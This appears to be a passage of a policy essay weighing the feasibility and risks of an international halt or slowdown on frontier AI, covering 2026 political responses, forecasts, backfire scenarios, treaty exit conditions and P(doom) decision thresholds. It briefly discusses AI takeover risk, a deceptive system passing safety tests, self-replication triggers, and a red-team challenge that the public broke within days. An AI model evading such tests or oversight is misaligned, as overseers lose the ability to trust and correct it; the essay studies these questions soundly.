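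However, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. His plan starts by placing outside reviewers inside the companies, then moves to shared standards among democracies and finally a global agreement. The leaders of the largest US developers therefore support a slowdown in principle, but none of them asked for a halt. Their support still makes a halt somewhat more likely than if they all insisted on racing. It is also unclear whether competition law would let the companies agree among themselves to slow down.

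### How governments answered

Trump rejected the idea within two days, writing that the only guardrails the United States needs are a strong and smart president. The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser interviewed in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), thought any agreement was "a long way" off. He said that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wanted a serious dialogue on frontier model safety, but that the two countries had not even agreed on which models to test or how.

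Amodei's proposal was especially unlikely to win support in China because he also wants the United States to keep refusing to sell China advanced chips. Anyone in Beijing who already suspected that the slowdown was meant to protect an American lead could take this as confirmation. A halt that also stopped the United States would be easier to defend against that suspicion, though the United States would have to give up more.

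On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a fairly light form of careful development.

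Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put this in a written statement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Trump also said that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and will work on them together, but Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him ruling out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump still thinks that whoever wins the race wins.

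The meeting is some evidence that the two governments can agree on AI at the highest level, only two months after both had dismissed a slowdown. But both can keep this promise without slowing the training of any model, and nobody has said how either would check on the other. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. But a government can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still want more capable AI as soon as possible, as Amodei did for years.

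A few politicians want a halt. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of something a thousand times smarter. In Britain, Philip Hunt, a former minister who sits in the House of Lords, wants the government to lead negotiations for a moratorium on superintelligence.

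### Broad concern and shallow concern

Politicians may change their minds if voters want them to, and 43% of respondents in the survey that Roussel and colleagues cite were at least somewhat concerned about extinction. But this figure doesn't show what people would give up, or whether they care more about AI than about prices and jobs.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of voters favor a halt and 20% oppose it. But only 2% of voters would change their vote to get a halt, while 4% would change theirs to prevent one, perhaps because they work in AI or have savings in it. A candidate who backs the halt would lose a net two points, although supporters outnumber opponents three to one. If an accident raised the 2% to 6%, the candidate would gain two points, even if no one's opinion of a halt had changed.

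A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A made a related criticism of its politics. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election and the winner makes a deal with China. The reader thought that most politicians see AI and China as separate problems, and that if voters did become angry about AI, the candidate with the simplest answer would win. That answer might be a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader did not think drastic measures were beyond the United States, which once banned alcohol. If the reader is right, a halt would benefit from being simple to explain, but it would have to compete with other simple answers that let AI development continue.

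### The odds on record

The most explicit forecasts, published by the AI Futures Project, put the chance of Plan A or something like it between 3% and 20%. These are not the odds of a halt. A treaty like MIRI's would require more of governments, so a forecaster who gives Plan A a 10% chance would presumably give that treaty a lower one.

Kokotajlo soon revised his own estimates. In an interview for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the host said that the Hugging Face break-in had led Kokotajlo to raise the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18%. He had also lowered the chance of Plan D, a race at close to full speed, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo said he found the employees' statement very encouraging because the people building AI were in effect asking for something other than Plan D.

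| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 15% | 18% |
| Plan D | 30% | 20% |
| Everything else | 55% | 62% |

Seven of the ten points that left Plan D went to other outcomes, such as the United States slowing down a little without a deal. Eli Lifland estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 28% under Plan A, 75% under Plan D and 55% if the United States regulates its own companies alone. If all seven points went to that last outcome, the revision would lower the overall risk by about 2.8 points. Half of that reduction would come from Plan A, so tracking only the chance of an international deal would miss the other half.

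The revision dates from early August, before Trump rejected a slowdown and signed a voluntary accord instead. Anyone who raised their estimate because of the employees' statement should have lowered it somewhat in September, then perhaps raised it slightly after the November meeting. The forecasters also recommend the plan whose chances they are estimating, which could make them too hopeful. But they think the plan is more likely to fail than succeed, so they can hardly have let their hopes decide the number.

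Kokotajlo's regret about the scenario may matter more than the three extra points. In *AI 2040*, the United States does almost nothing important until it has a deal with China. He now thinks it should regulate its own companies first, because that is politically easier and would make a deal more likely. Rodriguez and Cox report that he doesn't fear the delay because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. *America First*, an online essay responding to the employees' statement, also asks whether the United States could set the pace alone. It starts from the point that people who know how hard global coordination is may not try to slow AI at all, although they need that coordination only if China could otherwise overtake. If Kokotajlo is right, the first thing to estimate is the chance that Washington acts. His argument supports a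 slowdown or a short halt much more than a long halt, which would still give a Chinese developer time to catch up.

#### What past agreements add

Supporters of a halt often point to treaties that once seemed unlikely. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, cites the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. These treaties show that rivals can agree to give up dangerous weapons, but not how often such efforts succeed, because Hunt chose successes. A fair count would also include failures, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month halt in AI development.

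The successes also differ from a halt. Hahn points out that arms control limited what states did with nuclear physics but left the research alone, and that its inspection systems took decades to build. The closest precedent for a research pause is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on precautions for the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Hahn concludes that a pause is "structurally unlikely" because complying would be irrational for both the United States and China. It is reasonable to think a pause unlikely, but complying would be irrational for both only if both governments think the danger is fairly small, as the models of the race between states showed.

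Kokotajlo prefers the precedent of the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from enemies to allies. Their staffs planned the war together and were in constant contact, even as Soviet spies stole the secrets of the atomic bomb. He thinks cooperation on AI would look more like that than like a treaty that both sides sign and then carry out separately. The alliance shows how quickly relations between rivals can change, but both countries were fighting an enemy that nobody could doubt existed.

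### Does calling a halt infeasible make it so?

Many people who would like a halt see odds like these and decide to work for something else. In 2023, Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture and a co-author called Gabe attacked this reasoning in a forum post. Too many AI safety researchers, investors and politicians had told the pair that they would love AI progress to stop but thought a stop was infeasible, so they supported milder policies in public and, to be taken seriously, kept quiet about wanting a stop.

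Leahy and Gabe called this lying and also thought it was bad strategy. When they asked for a halt, people told them that they were a small minority and that most AI safety experts thought developers could safely continue. They blamed this on the experts who privately agreed with them, and wrote that anyone who feels stuck in the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable, is part of that window.

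This could happen even if everyone involved wanted a halt. Suppose 100 officials all privately favor one, but most are afraid of looking foolish. Ten will say publicly that they want a halt whatever anyone else does. Another 15 will speak up once 10 people have, 25 more once 25 have, and the last 50 once 50 have. The first 10 bring in the next 15, those 25 bring in another 25, and those 50 bring in the rest.

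Now suppose five of the first ten decide that a halt is infeasible and keep quiet. The other five speak, but they are too few to prompt anyone else to speak. All 100 still want a halt, but a journalist would count only five supporters, and the five who kept quiet would think they had been right.

| What changes | How many speak first | How many speak in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 |
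| Five of the first ten keep quiet | 5 | 5 |
| The group of 15 waits for 20 speakers instead of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The last 50 do not want a halt | 10 | 50 |

The third row is less encouraging for Leahy and Gabe. The ten are completely candid but persuade nobody, because the next group is waiting for more than ten people to speak out first. In the last row, half the officials stay silent because they disagree. One commenter on the post raised this possibility by asking whether most people at the organisations concerned really believed that all progress should stop. The commenter feared that the new standard would lead people to treat honest disagreement as dishonesty.

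Some of the silence in AI companies does seem to come from caution. Of the 1,134 people who had signed the employees' statement by 28 July, 267 did so anonymously, although the statement was mild and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it. The nine hours in September also look like the threshold example, because one leader spoke and three rivals followed. But all four had seen the same break-in at Hugging Face, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a public warning. They may have reached the same view separately and only needed an occasion to say so. Either way, many observers would have called such a joint statement unlikely a year earlier.

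#### Candour and compromise

Leahy and Gabe's charge of lying is weaker than their point about strategy. The most popular reply to their post argued by analogy that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is easier to get, and is dishonest only if they hide that they would prefer $20. Another commenter, who works in animal advocacy, added that social movements usually have to compromise and start from what people already accept. A third answered that a movement also benefits from a few people with more radical demands, because they make everyone else's demands seem moderate.

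Karnofsky had already shown that one person can say publicly what he wants while working on what he thinks he can get. He published his wish for a worldwide pause while he worked on responsible scaling policies. Leahy and Gabe called Christiano, who had helped develop those policies, the "loudest silence" of all, but by November 2026 he was warning of an AI takeover in public lectures.

In the high-risk example, the break-even formula showed that a group needed about a 6.2% chance of success to justify giving up its safety research to campaign for a halt. Saying publicly that one wants a halt takes much less time. If the lost research time added only 0.1 percentage points of risk and a halt would remove 40, speaking would need to raise the chance of a halt by more than 0.25 percentage points to be worthwhile. So someone who thinks a halt is unlikely can have good reason to spend their career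 on something else, but little reason to hide that they would prefer one. The main exception is someone who would lose real influence by speaking, such as an official whom colleagues would stop consulting, because that loss could add much more than 0.1 points of risk.

The same argument applies to talk of a race with China. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Kokotajlo that writing about the race so much in *AI 2040* strengthens the idea. Kokotajlo replied that he was trying to start from what policymakers already believe, but conceded that Ngo might be right. The alternative is to tell policymakers that a country doesn't win by building the AI first if it then loses control of it.

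### Low odds without defeatism

Advocates should still not exaggerate the odds of a halt. Donors choosing between a campaign and a research group need an honest figure, as do young researchers choosing a career. Someone who believes a halt has a 3% chance but claims 30% misleads them as badly as someone who hides a wish for a halt.

Kokotajlo does not exaggerate the odds. Speaking about Plan A in Axios' *First look*, he said it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. An honest low estimate also specifies the agreement, the period it covers, and what would change the estimate. People become defeatist when they repeat the estimate as though their own behavior could not affect the outcome. Saying "a halt is off the table" sounds like a forecast, such as "governments will probably not agree to a halt by 2030," but it also discourages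 people from asking for a halt.

Estimates of this kind can quickly become outdated. Take the version of the threshold example where only five officials speak. If an accident persuades four more to speak, the total rises to nine, but if it persuades five more, the total rises to 100. The two situations would look almost the same until the tenth official spoke. Forecasters should therefore expect long periods of little change with occasional large jumps, and be modest about predicting when the jumps will come.

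The Hugging Face break-in caused the clearest jump of 2026. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and soon said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adjust. Amodei gave it as one of two main reasons for his September essay. Trump heard about it and did not change course. In November, Bessent argued for speed, saying that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defense is for American companies to stay at the frontier. An accident can therefore make a halt less likely if governments see it as an attack by a rival, or as proof that they need stronger AI to protect themselves.

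Political will could also arrive too late. One participant in a forum debate expects it to come from visible job losses and from AI systems that seem like strange and possibly dangerous people. By then, a company might already be developing a system that could take over, and there might be time for an executive order but not a treaty.

Advocates have reason to prepare for a halt while the odds of one are still low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an accident or an election suddenly makes governments willing to stop. Suppose also that willing governments would achieve a working halt 20% of the time if nobody had drafted an agreement or built the tools to verify it, and 50% of the time if somebody had. Preparation would then raise the overall chance of a halt from 2% to 5%, even if it persuaded no officials in advance.

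## Could a failed, partial or badly timed halt be worse than none?

Working for an unlikely halt makes sense only if failure does little damage. The break-even formula includes that damage in *F*, the risk after a failed campaign. In the high-risk example, it adds half a percentage point. If failure instead raised the risk from 60% to 65%, the campaign would need a 15.6% chance of success rather than 6.2%. A signed agreement could also do harm if some developers evade it, if it ends suddenly, or if it never ends.

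Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a push for one, could backfire, apart from delaying the benefits of AI. He gives no probabilities but calls them "many and quite plausible". He adds that a failed push could also do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research as a milder alternative. One reader answered that several items on the list describe only a pause that didn't work, which doesn't make racing ahead any safer. The objection is fair, because a harm counts against trying for a halt only if it leaves the world at greater risk than carrying on would have.

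### Work that moves elsewhere

A ban that only careful developers obey leaves AI development to less careful ones. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) assumed that a real pause would cover only some Western countries. It predicted that illegal labs in those countries would rent chips abroad, the least cautious researchers would work remotely for foreign companies, and governments outside the pause would subsidise AI to get ahead.

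*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* applies this worry to the global ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The ban might fail to stop superintelligence and only change who builds it. According to the longest reply to the post, a ban makes a secret project less likely, because chips and people are harder to gather, but a poor ban may make any secret project that does exist more likely to finish first.

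To see how badly a ban would have to fail to be worse than none, suppose it stops every open project, but a secret one would be three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, up to certainty.

| Risk without a ban | Risk if a secret project succeeds | The ban raises the risk if a secret project's chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 33% |
| 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |
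| 95% | 100% | 95% |

People who think the present course is nearly hopeless have little to fear from a botched halt, because the risk they see can't rise much further. People who put the risk at 5% or 20% need to consider whether a secret project would succeed more than one time in three.

In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 dialogue, a supporter of a pause becomes warier of the idea after talking to antra, who works on alignment at Anima Labs. antra argues that few people now look for ways to build powerful AI with modest computing power because they expect the big companies to get there first through scale. A pause would hold those companies back and draw money and talent into that search. The search would still need billions of dollars and many megawatts, but not a giant data centre. antra doubts that governments could regulate training for more than three or four years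 before somebody defected.

Commenters replied that companies already pay for worthwhile efficiency gains, and that nobody can hide a multi-gigawatt data centre. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* adds that even a ban people could evade would slow research, because researchers generally want to publish and to have society approve of their work. These replies are convincing for the first years of a halt. They get weaker as training runs shrink, and antra's figure of three or four years is a guess about how soon that will matter.

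A pause can also shift AI work elsewhere even if everyone complies. Bostrom warns that a government might exempt national security from its pause. Development would then move from companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. A well-verified international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid this, but a purely national one probably would not.

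### A jump when the halt ends

During a halt, chips may keep improving and researchers may keep having ideas. When the halt ends, developers can use all of these advances at once. People in the field call this backlog an overhang. It worries them because sudden progress leaves little time to notice a fault in one system before the next arrives.

Belrose pointed out that the 2023 proposals for a halt mostly did not restrict hardware research. If chips kept doubling in performance for their price every two and a half years, they would be 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, developers could get nearly a million times as much from the same money after a ten-year halt. If the halt slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of that pace, they could get 48 times as much, and if it also stopped chips from improving, only 3 times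 as much.

The size of the jump therefore depends on what the halt covers, and that has changed in the plans since 2023. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research, and the hardwired pause would leave the world with fewer training chips than it started with, although factories could switch back to making them. The overhang is still a good objection to a ban that covers only large training runs.

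Governments could also lift a halt gradually, but Belrose doubted that this would fully solve the problem. If they released a 16-fold backlog over five years while chips kept improving, the hardware that developers are allowed to use would double six times instead of the usual two, which is three times the normal pace. If they released it over 20 years, the pace would be only one and a half times normal.

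### Halts that come too early, and campaigns that fail

Bostrom shares titotal's worry that a failed campaign would discredit later warnings. He adds that a pause could come too early, leading people to decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause is a partial test of whether a failed call for a halt does harm. According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of that year's online debate about pausing, the debate's organisers could not find one participant willing to defend such a short pause, although many had signed the letter. Most people thought companies would need six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed. Three years later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and the heads of the largest developers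 supported a slowdown in principle, so the failed call clearly didn't discredit the idea for good. It may have lost the idea some support, though nobody can measure how much, and the Hugging Face break-in probably did more than the letter to change minds.

A campaign that looks likely to succeed could also be dangerous, because companies might rush to finish before the ban. The reply to the IABIED post accepts that a looming ban could make some reckless acts happen sooner, but doubts that it would cause many new ones, since a company losing a close race has the same motive. Recklessness with weaker systems also does less damage. Companies might even behave better for a while, to show that a ban is unnecessary. Neither side offers evidence on which effect is larger.

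Bostrom also fears that a campaign could polarise opinion, radicalise a few people into violence, or drive AI companies to unite against it and sideline their own safety researchers. In the 2023 debate, one safety researcher worried that public pressure would make companies choose safety work for how it looks rather than how much it helps. These harms would probably add less risk than a secret superintelligence project, but they could happen without a treaty, so they belong in *F* even when a halt is very unlikely.

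### A halt that nobody ends

Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*, argued in the same debate that a temporary halt could last indefinitely. The moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending, though scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Germany's 2011 suspension of nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Strict regulation can also cause a long halt without a formal ban, as it did for decades with new nuclear plants in the United States.

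AI might be especially prone to this. If governments demand proof that a system is safe, and a deceptive system could pass every test, nobody may ever be able to provide that proof. The overhang adds to the problem, because a restart becomes more frightening the longer a halt lasts. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of restrictions that have no fixed end and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Three years on, no major government has imposed even a short halt on frontier development.

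Bostrom describes how procrastination could have the same result. Just as a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may keep putting off the last step, the people in charge may think "not today" whenever the date for launching superintelligence arrives. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because each new group of leaders, if never very old or very ill, has its own good reasons to wait a few decades. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but perhaps not if one international body controlled the timing.

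This objection conflicts with the one about secret projects, because a halt that rivals can easily evade is unlikely to keep the world without superintelligence forever. The two harms can occur together only in a limited way, if law-abiding developers stay stopped for decades and someone else eventually builds it. This could happen under a treaty with weak inspections and no agreed way to end the halt.

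Even a permanent halt is worse than present development only if the world without superintelligence is bad enough. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thinks that without AI there is a more than 50% chance that humanity is dead or heading for social collapse within a century. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that none of the non-AI problems comes close to 50%. A 50% chance over a century is about 0.7% a year. Under the stopping rule for people who care about the whole future, with safety research at *k* = 0.1, that rate justifies ending the wait when AI risk has fallen to about 6.5%, compared with 1% under the earlier figure of 0.1% a year. But Alexander's 50% includes decline that humanity could recover from, so it overstates the danger to use in that rule.

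### The power to enforce it

Barnett also worried about what a long halt would require of governments. He estimated that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also the ceiling in MIRI's later draft. That much compute cost only around $1 million in 2023, and he thought governments would need something like a worldwide police state to stop everyone who could afford it. Belrose thought the body that enforced a global ban could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

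In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments already ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Alexander calls the fear of a world dictatorship silly, because treaties that fail usually go unsigned or don't work. He expects people to stop supporting a ban once it interferes with their laptops.

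Both answers work for a halt that needs inspectors only in large data centres. Alexander's answer works for a longer halt only because he concedes that the halt would collapse. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Why a research ban?* that controls would become onerous once people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, which is why their ban also covers research. So the threat to liberty depends mostly on how long the halt lasts and how well it limits algorithmic progress.

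War is a more immediate danger. Belrose expected hostility between countries that pause and those that don't, and quoted Yudkowsky's view that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Attacking a nuclear power's data centre would be far riskier than attacking a small country's, which is a strong reason to want both the United States and China in any agreement before anyone tries to enforce it.

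### Does human cloning show that bans work?

Supporters of a halt often reply that a ban would have to fail in a surprising way to be worse than unrestricted development, because bans usually reduce whatever they forbid. Their favorite example is human cloning. Nobody is known to have produced a cloned child, and preventing it took a strong taboo rather than a police state.

Barnett gave several reasons to doubt the comparison with human cloning. No group of rich companies was racing to clone people. Each clone might cost tens of millions of dollars, while a trained AI is cheap to copy. AI could bring much larger and quicker rewards, its chips have many harmless uses, and few people feel disgust at a chatbot. A supporter of a ban replied that taboos can change, since eugenics was respectable until the Nazis, and that governments would at first need to control only huge concentrations of chips.

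The example does show that a ban need not create a thriving underground industry, but not what happens when the rewards are enormous. Another forum user suggested a less encouraging comparison, illegal painkillers. People want them badly, small groups can make them, and they are more dangerous than the legal product. Prohibition may still reduce the total harm in such a case, but that isn't obvious.

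AI currently looks more like cloning in one important respect, because training a frontier model takes about 100,000 chips and very scarce skills. If efficiency gains cut the number of chips to 16, AI would look more like painkillers. The claim that only a surprising failure could make a ban harmful is therefore plausible for a well-inspected global halt of a few years, but much weaker for a halt that leaves out a capable state or lasts until small groups can train dangerous models in secret.

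### Pausing when tests show danger

In 2023, many people who disliked a fixed pause preferred a conditional one. Developers would continue until a model reached a set level of dangerous ability, then stop until they could show they had dealt with the danger. The trigger might be a model that can complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help.

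A conditional pause largely avoids stopping too early, and it gives researchers stronger models to study before the stop. By itself it does nothing about secret projects, and an overhang can still build up once the pause begins. It also relies on clear tests, and Anthropic's original scaling policy, a voluntary version of such a pause, lacked them. Governments could remove the competitive pressure by binding every developer, but they would have the same problem with the tests. They could set a low trigger to be safe, but the lower it is, the more the pause resembles an early one.

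Alexander describes a "surgical" pause, in which the leading side stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes just before its rival catches up. With a two-year lead, it would wait almost two years. He points out that nobody may know when either moment has come. Bostrom notes that this kind of pause needs no enforcement body and ends by itself, but can't last longer than the lead.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

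A 2026 forum proposal would slow AI development so that as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years. Nobody would have to choose when to stop or restart, and society would keep learning from slightly better systems. If it worked, the slowdown would remove the danger of a permanent ban and most of the danger of a sudden jump.

A slowdown would remove the jump only if it also slowed the supply of chips and ideas. If a government capped training runs while chips kept improving at their usual pace, an overhang would build up just as it does during a pause, and all of it would be available if the policy collapsed. Critics of the proposal added that choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing the right moment to pause, and that a pause is simpler to enforce. A more serious objection, for anyone who expects safety research to be slow, is that a slowdown with a fixed speed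 continues even if nobody understands the latest systems. One commenter therefore preferred progress in steps, with a halt after each step until researchers broadly agree that they understand the most powerful models, though this would bring back the problem of deciding when to restart.

### Agreeing in advance how a halt ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies that problem for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. Signatories would end the halt by raising the cap in stages, which should make any jump smaller. Earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment offer little help, because none of those Finke surveyed sets conditions for deciding that its whole purpose has been achieved. They mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave.

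Finke grades seven kinds of condition by four standards. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real risk, even when companies try to satisfy it with little effort or opponents try to block it. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it holds. The other two standards are how much freedom a condition leaves each state and how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
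|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties will write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

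Only progress in safety and preparedness scores high on accuracy, and it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have ended the halt too early. A condition based on incidents could instead make the halt last too long, since anyone who wanted it to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

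Finke recommends combining a fixed term with conditions. The first limits would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties still could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end the treaty. A state could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. That would give the other parties some chance to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up.

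This design addresses the fear of a permanent ban, because the halt ends if disagreement continues. But it increases the danger of ending the halt too soon. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and *k* = 0.1, the risk after seven years would still be about 25%. That is above the 19% threshold at which people who count only those now alive would launch, and far above the 1% threshold for people who count the whole future. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could also spend its last year preparing to race, as Finke warns. Similar withdrawal clauses have a mixed history. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

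If the halt instead continued by default, it would be less likely to end too early but more likely to become permanent. The better default depends on which mistake people fear more, and governments may not be the only ones entitled to choose. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring a vote to end a halt would give the people who bear the risk a say, but it would not measure the risk, and a majority could vote to restart too early as easily as too late.

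## When does the level of risk still decide?

A halt cannot remove more risk than there is, so its harms are more likely to outweigh its benefits when the danger is small. Daniel Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett disagreed about a pause largely for this reason, in the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause, timed for when developers are about to reach AGI, would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett answered that his own P(doom) was not much above 10%, so hardly any measure could do that much. Another commenter pointed out that the relevant figure is the risk if somebody builds AGI. For someone who puts P(doom) at 10% and the chance of AGI at one half, that figure is 20%, so a pause could remove more risk than Barnett's reply suggests.

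Kokotajlo and Barnett agreed that, for someone who counts only people now alive, a one-year pause has to reduce the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points to make up for the 0.7% of people who would die while waiting for advanced AI. If the pause removes a fraction *h* of the risk, the risk without a pause has to be above 0.7/*h* percent.

| Share of the risk removed | Minimum risk for a one-year pause | Minimum risk for a ten-year pause |
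|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 70% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 28% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 8.8% |

Kokotajlo also guessed that a well-timed one-year pause would provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Suppose ten years would remove 80% of the risk, and the first year alone 40%. The first year is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1.75%, but the other nine are worthwhile only if it is above about 16%. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the first year but not the other nine, while someone at 60% should want all ten. Barnett thought a one-year pause might be worthwhile but doubted that it would improve safety in the ways people expected. These thresholds are lower for people who also count future generations.

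The same ceiling applies to all work on survival. Forethought's *Better Futures* compares raising humanity's chance of survival with improving the future that survivors would get. If the chance of survival is 80% and survivors can expect a future only 10% as good as the best possible one, an extra percentage point of quality adds eight times as much value as an extra percentage point of survival. The philosopher William MacAskill concludes in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* that the two deserve roughly similar priority, since quality is probably harder to improve. In the discussion under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he adds that the argument gets much weaker as P(doom) rises. If the chance of survival is 20%, the ratio falls from eight to two. The level of risk therefore affects how much effort should go into preventing an AI catastrophe rather than improving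 the future in other ways.

### Whether to race

*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* names Carl Shulman as the researcher who would take reliable estimates of P(doom) over billions of dollars for risk reduction. Commenting on *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, Shulman argued that such estimates can change the verdict on whether an action helps or harms. His example was racing to AGI, in which a country accepts a higher chance of an accidental catastrophe in return for a lower chance that a rival gets there first and misuses the technology.

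Karnofsky made a similar point in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). If there were good arguments that alignment will be very hard, he argued, donors could spend heavily on spreading them and promoting cooperation. If there were good arguments that it won't be, they could spend just as heavily on helping the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely move faster.

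An invented example shows where the sign changes. A country has a 50% chance of building AGI first if it is careful and 80% if it races. Racing also multiplies the risk of an accidental catastrophe, *r*, by 1.5. Let *m* be the harm from a rival's victory as a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. The expected loss is *r* + 0.5*m*(1 − *r*) if the country is careful and 1.5*r* + 0.2*m*(1 − 1.5*r*) if it races. Racing is therefore better if

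*r* < 0.3*m* / (0.5 + 0.2*m*).

| Harm from a rival's victory, compared with a catastrophe | Racing is better if the accident risk is below |
|---|---|
| One-fiftieth as bad | 1.2% |
| One-tenth as bad | 5.8% |
| Half as bad | 25% |
| Equally bad | 43% |

harsimony, who wrote the post, replied that a P(doom) above 1% is enough to settle the sign, because even a 1% chance of extinction should make everyone very cautious. That is nearly true in the first row but not in the others. The level matters here because racing multiplies the risk. If racing added two percentage points of risk at every level, a country would hardly need to know the level to decide.

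*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* criticizes Shulman for giving no thresholds. It asks for statements such as "race below 2%, never race above 10%, and keep racing as a last resort in between", with figures made up for illustration. In the second row of the table, the country needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 5.8%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. If the country can't find out which, it should be careful. Finding out would let it race if the risk is 1%, which is worth as much to it as removing 1.2 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Finding out whether the risk is 20% or 60% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the country should be careful either way.

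### When careful development is nearly hopeless

Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, careful development removes hardly any risk, and pursuing a halt may be the best option even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the risk is 95%, a halt would lower it to 20%, and safety research would lower it by one percentage point. If neither a failed campaign nor the delay from a halt does any harm, a campaign for the halt needs only a 1.3% chance of success to reduce risk more than research would. If research would remove a tenth of a point, the campaign needs only a 0.13% chance.

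A risk estimate as high as 95% supports campaigning for a halt at low odds of success only if the estimate comes from the belief that the technical problem is too hard to solve in time. Someone might instead put the risk at 95% because companies are reckless, and believe that ordinary care would cut it to 30%. A campaign for a halt would then need an 87% chance of success to beat a campaign for ordinary care that was sure to work.

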